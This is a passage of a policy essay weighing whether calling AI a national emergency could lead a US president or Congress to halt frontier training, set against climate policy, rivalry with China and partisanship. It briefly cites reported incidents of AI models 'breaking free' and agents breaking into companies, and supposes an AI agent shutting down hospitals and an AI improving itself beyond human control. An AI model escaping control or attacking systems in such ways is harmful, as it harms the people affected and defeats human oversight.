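| Slow harm | Nothing happens until AI causes a sudden disaster |
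| Costly remedy | Less resistance than to fuel rationing, unless the economy depends on AI investment |
| Ideology | Trump refuses, but a president who shared the advocates' views might agree |
| Great-power rivalry | Any president refuses unless China stops too |
| Reluctance | The president agrees if unpopular companies pay and voters see a benefit soon |

So far, the government's conduct in 2026 fits riskification best. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) reports that after the summer's incidents the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures, which lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc". TVW describes a voluntary arrangement under which intelligence agencies examine the most advanced models before release. In both cases the government treated AI as a security matter without declaring an emergency or stopping anyone.

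Either ideology or rivalry could explain Trump's opposition, because he dismisses the fears about AI and also wants to beat China. Biden's administration took the risks of AI seriously enough to regulate it, yet in 2023 its Pentagon rejected even a six-month pause. This suggests that rivalry is the better explanation, though the rejection came from a Pentagon official and not from the president.

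Unlike climate change, AI gives security institutions an enemy to fight, namely China. Autonomous AI agents that break into companies also resemble an enemy more than carbon dioxide does. But if the president sees China as the threat, he has a reason to order more AI training, so having an enemy could make a halt to training less likely.

Changing one detail of the example at a time shows which obstacle matters most. In the first version, an AI agent shuts down hospitals, a thousand people die, and investigators identify the company within a week. If slow harm were the main obstacle, the president would halt training. If rivalry were the main obstacle, he would punish the company, spend more on defence and let its competitors continue. In the second version, there has been no attack, but China offers to stop as well and to admit inspectors. If rivalry were the main obstacle, the president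 would halt training. If slow harm were, the offer would fail because voters would see no danger serious enough to justify a halt. In the third version, the president is sympathetic but there is neither an attack nor an offer, which was roughly Biden's position on climate.

A halt might need two or three of these changes together. Compared with climate change, the harm from AI can be sudden and easier to trace, and the immediate burden of a halt would fall on fewer people, but rivalry and military demand are stronger.

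### The case for calling AI an emergency

The case for treating AI as an emergency is stronger than it was for climate, because a halt to training looks more like the short, decisive action that emergency powers were designed for. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" to act, and that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. If an AI system could soon improve itself beyond human control, a law passed in 2029 would be useless. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

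A government could also enforce such an order. It would have to supervise a few companies, whose training runs fill large buildings with scarce chips and use as much electricity as a town. Nobody would have to stay indoors or stop driving. Ordinary risk management, by contrast, assumes that regulators will have time to learn from their mistakes. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, argues that even the slowdown the industry has discussed would not be enough (Vennavally-Rao, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, 2026). In September mathematicians urged the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to declare an AI emergency (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, 2026).

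The short window is also the weakest part of the argument. Hinton gave legislators a deadline and didn't predict a disaster on that date, but the "12 years" for climate also began as a deadline and came to be read as a prediction. If late 2027 arrives without a disaster, opponents will quote him.

If the safety work takes many years, as Lifland expects, a halt would have to last as long, and it would need a permanent law, an inspectorate and an agreement with China. Supporters answer that an emergency order could allow time to write that law. This is plausible, but it depends on the president wanting the law and not simply renewing the emergency each year.

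### The case against

The main danger of emergency language is that a government will accept it and then decide the emergency is China's progress. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a more extreme result, in which a country attacks a rival's data centres before the rival can gain an insurmountable lead. Climate policy had no real counterpart to either danger, since nobody responded to climate warnings by racing to emit more.

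Advocates can fairly reply that they did not start the race, and that the Pentagon refused a pause before any senator called AI an emergency. They also name a different referent object, or thing to be protected. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But speakers do not control which threat their audience takes them to mean. The phrase "national emergency" already refers to the nation, and the officials who would respond work on national security.

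The second objection is that alarm may turn AI into a party issue. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* traces how American environmentalism became partisan and less effective, and its most important advice is to make allies in both parties. The signs in 2026 are mixed. Trump has called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", and the ban's sponsors in Congress are a Democrat and an independent who sits with the Democrats. But 81 per cent of Americans in a poll that Sanders cited think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI, which must include many Republicans. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, notes that Sanders has worked with "unlikely allies" and expects AI to be an issue that no presidential candidate in 2028 can avoid. Whether AI then becomes as partisan as climate policy could depend on whether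 the candidates disagree along party lines.

Governments may also use these powers for other purposes. Trump used his energy emergency to supply data centres with electricity, and the Pentagon used a security designation against a company that wanted limits on military AI. In the worked example, a president who can halt training might stop every company except one that had supported him, or exempt all work for the armed forces. Development would then continue in secret, with fewer outsiders able to check it, while the public believed it had stopped.

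Supporters reply that the government used both of those powers without anyone declaring an AI emergency, so avoiding the word offers little protection. That is true only of existing powers, and halting training would probably require a new one. Congress could reduce the danger by passing a narrow law that expires on a set date, exempts no favoured companies and lets inspectors enter military projects. This would achieve most of what the advocates want without an emergency declaration.

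### How much one precedent can support

A single case should change anyone's mind only a little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that warnings of this kind lead to exceptional measures half the time or only a tenth of the time. Climate warnings have not led to such measures, which had a probability of 0.5 on the first view and 0.9 on the second. This raises the probability of the second view from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. If there is also an even chance that climate is irrelevant to AI, the probability rises only to about 57 per cent.

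Sears's wider list is more informative. If we exclude AI and count climate change once instead of twice, it has eight cases, four of which were at least partial successes. Four of the eight concern nuclear weapons, so those four are not independent, and Belfield disputes whether the ban on biological weapons succeeded. Still, the list is a reason not to treat climate change as the normal outcome. The successes came largely through treaties and negotiated restraint, which makes them better precedents for an agreement with China than for a declaration of emergency.

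The next year or two could provide better evidence than any analogy. Several developments would favour emergency framing:

- Congress or a president limits frontier training and gives the emergency as the reason, while similar countries that avoided the word do not act
- a substantial number of Republicans vote for the limits
- the Pentagon accepts them for its own projects

Others would count against it:

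- a president cites an AI emergency to speed up training or to punish a company for refusing military work
- support for regulation falls among Republicans after Democrats take up the word "emergency"
- Congress passes a licensing law that its sponsors defend as ordinary safety regulation, like the rules for aircraft

Sanders's bill will be an early test of Sears's argument. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Gioino expects Sanders to chair a Senate committee that can hold hearings. If Democrats voted the bill down because China would continue, that would be much stronger evidence for Sears than a veto by Trump, which either ideology or rivalry with China could explain.
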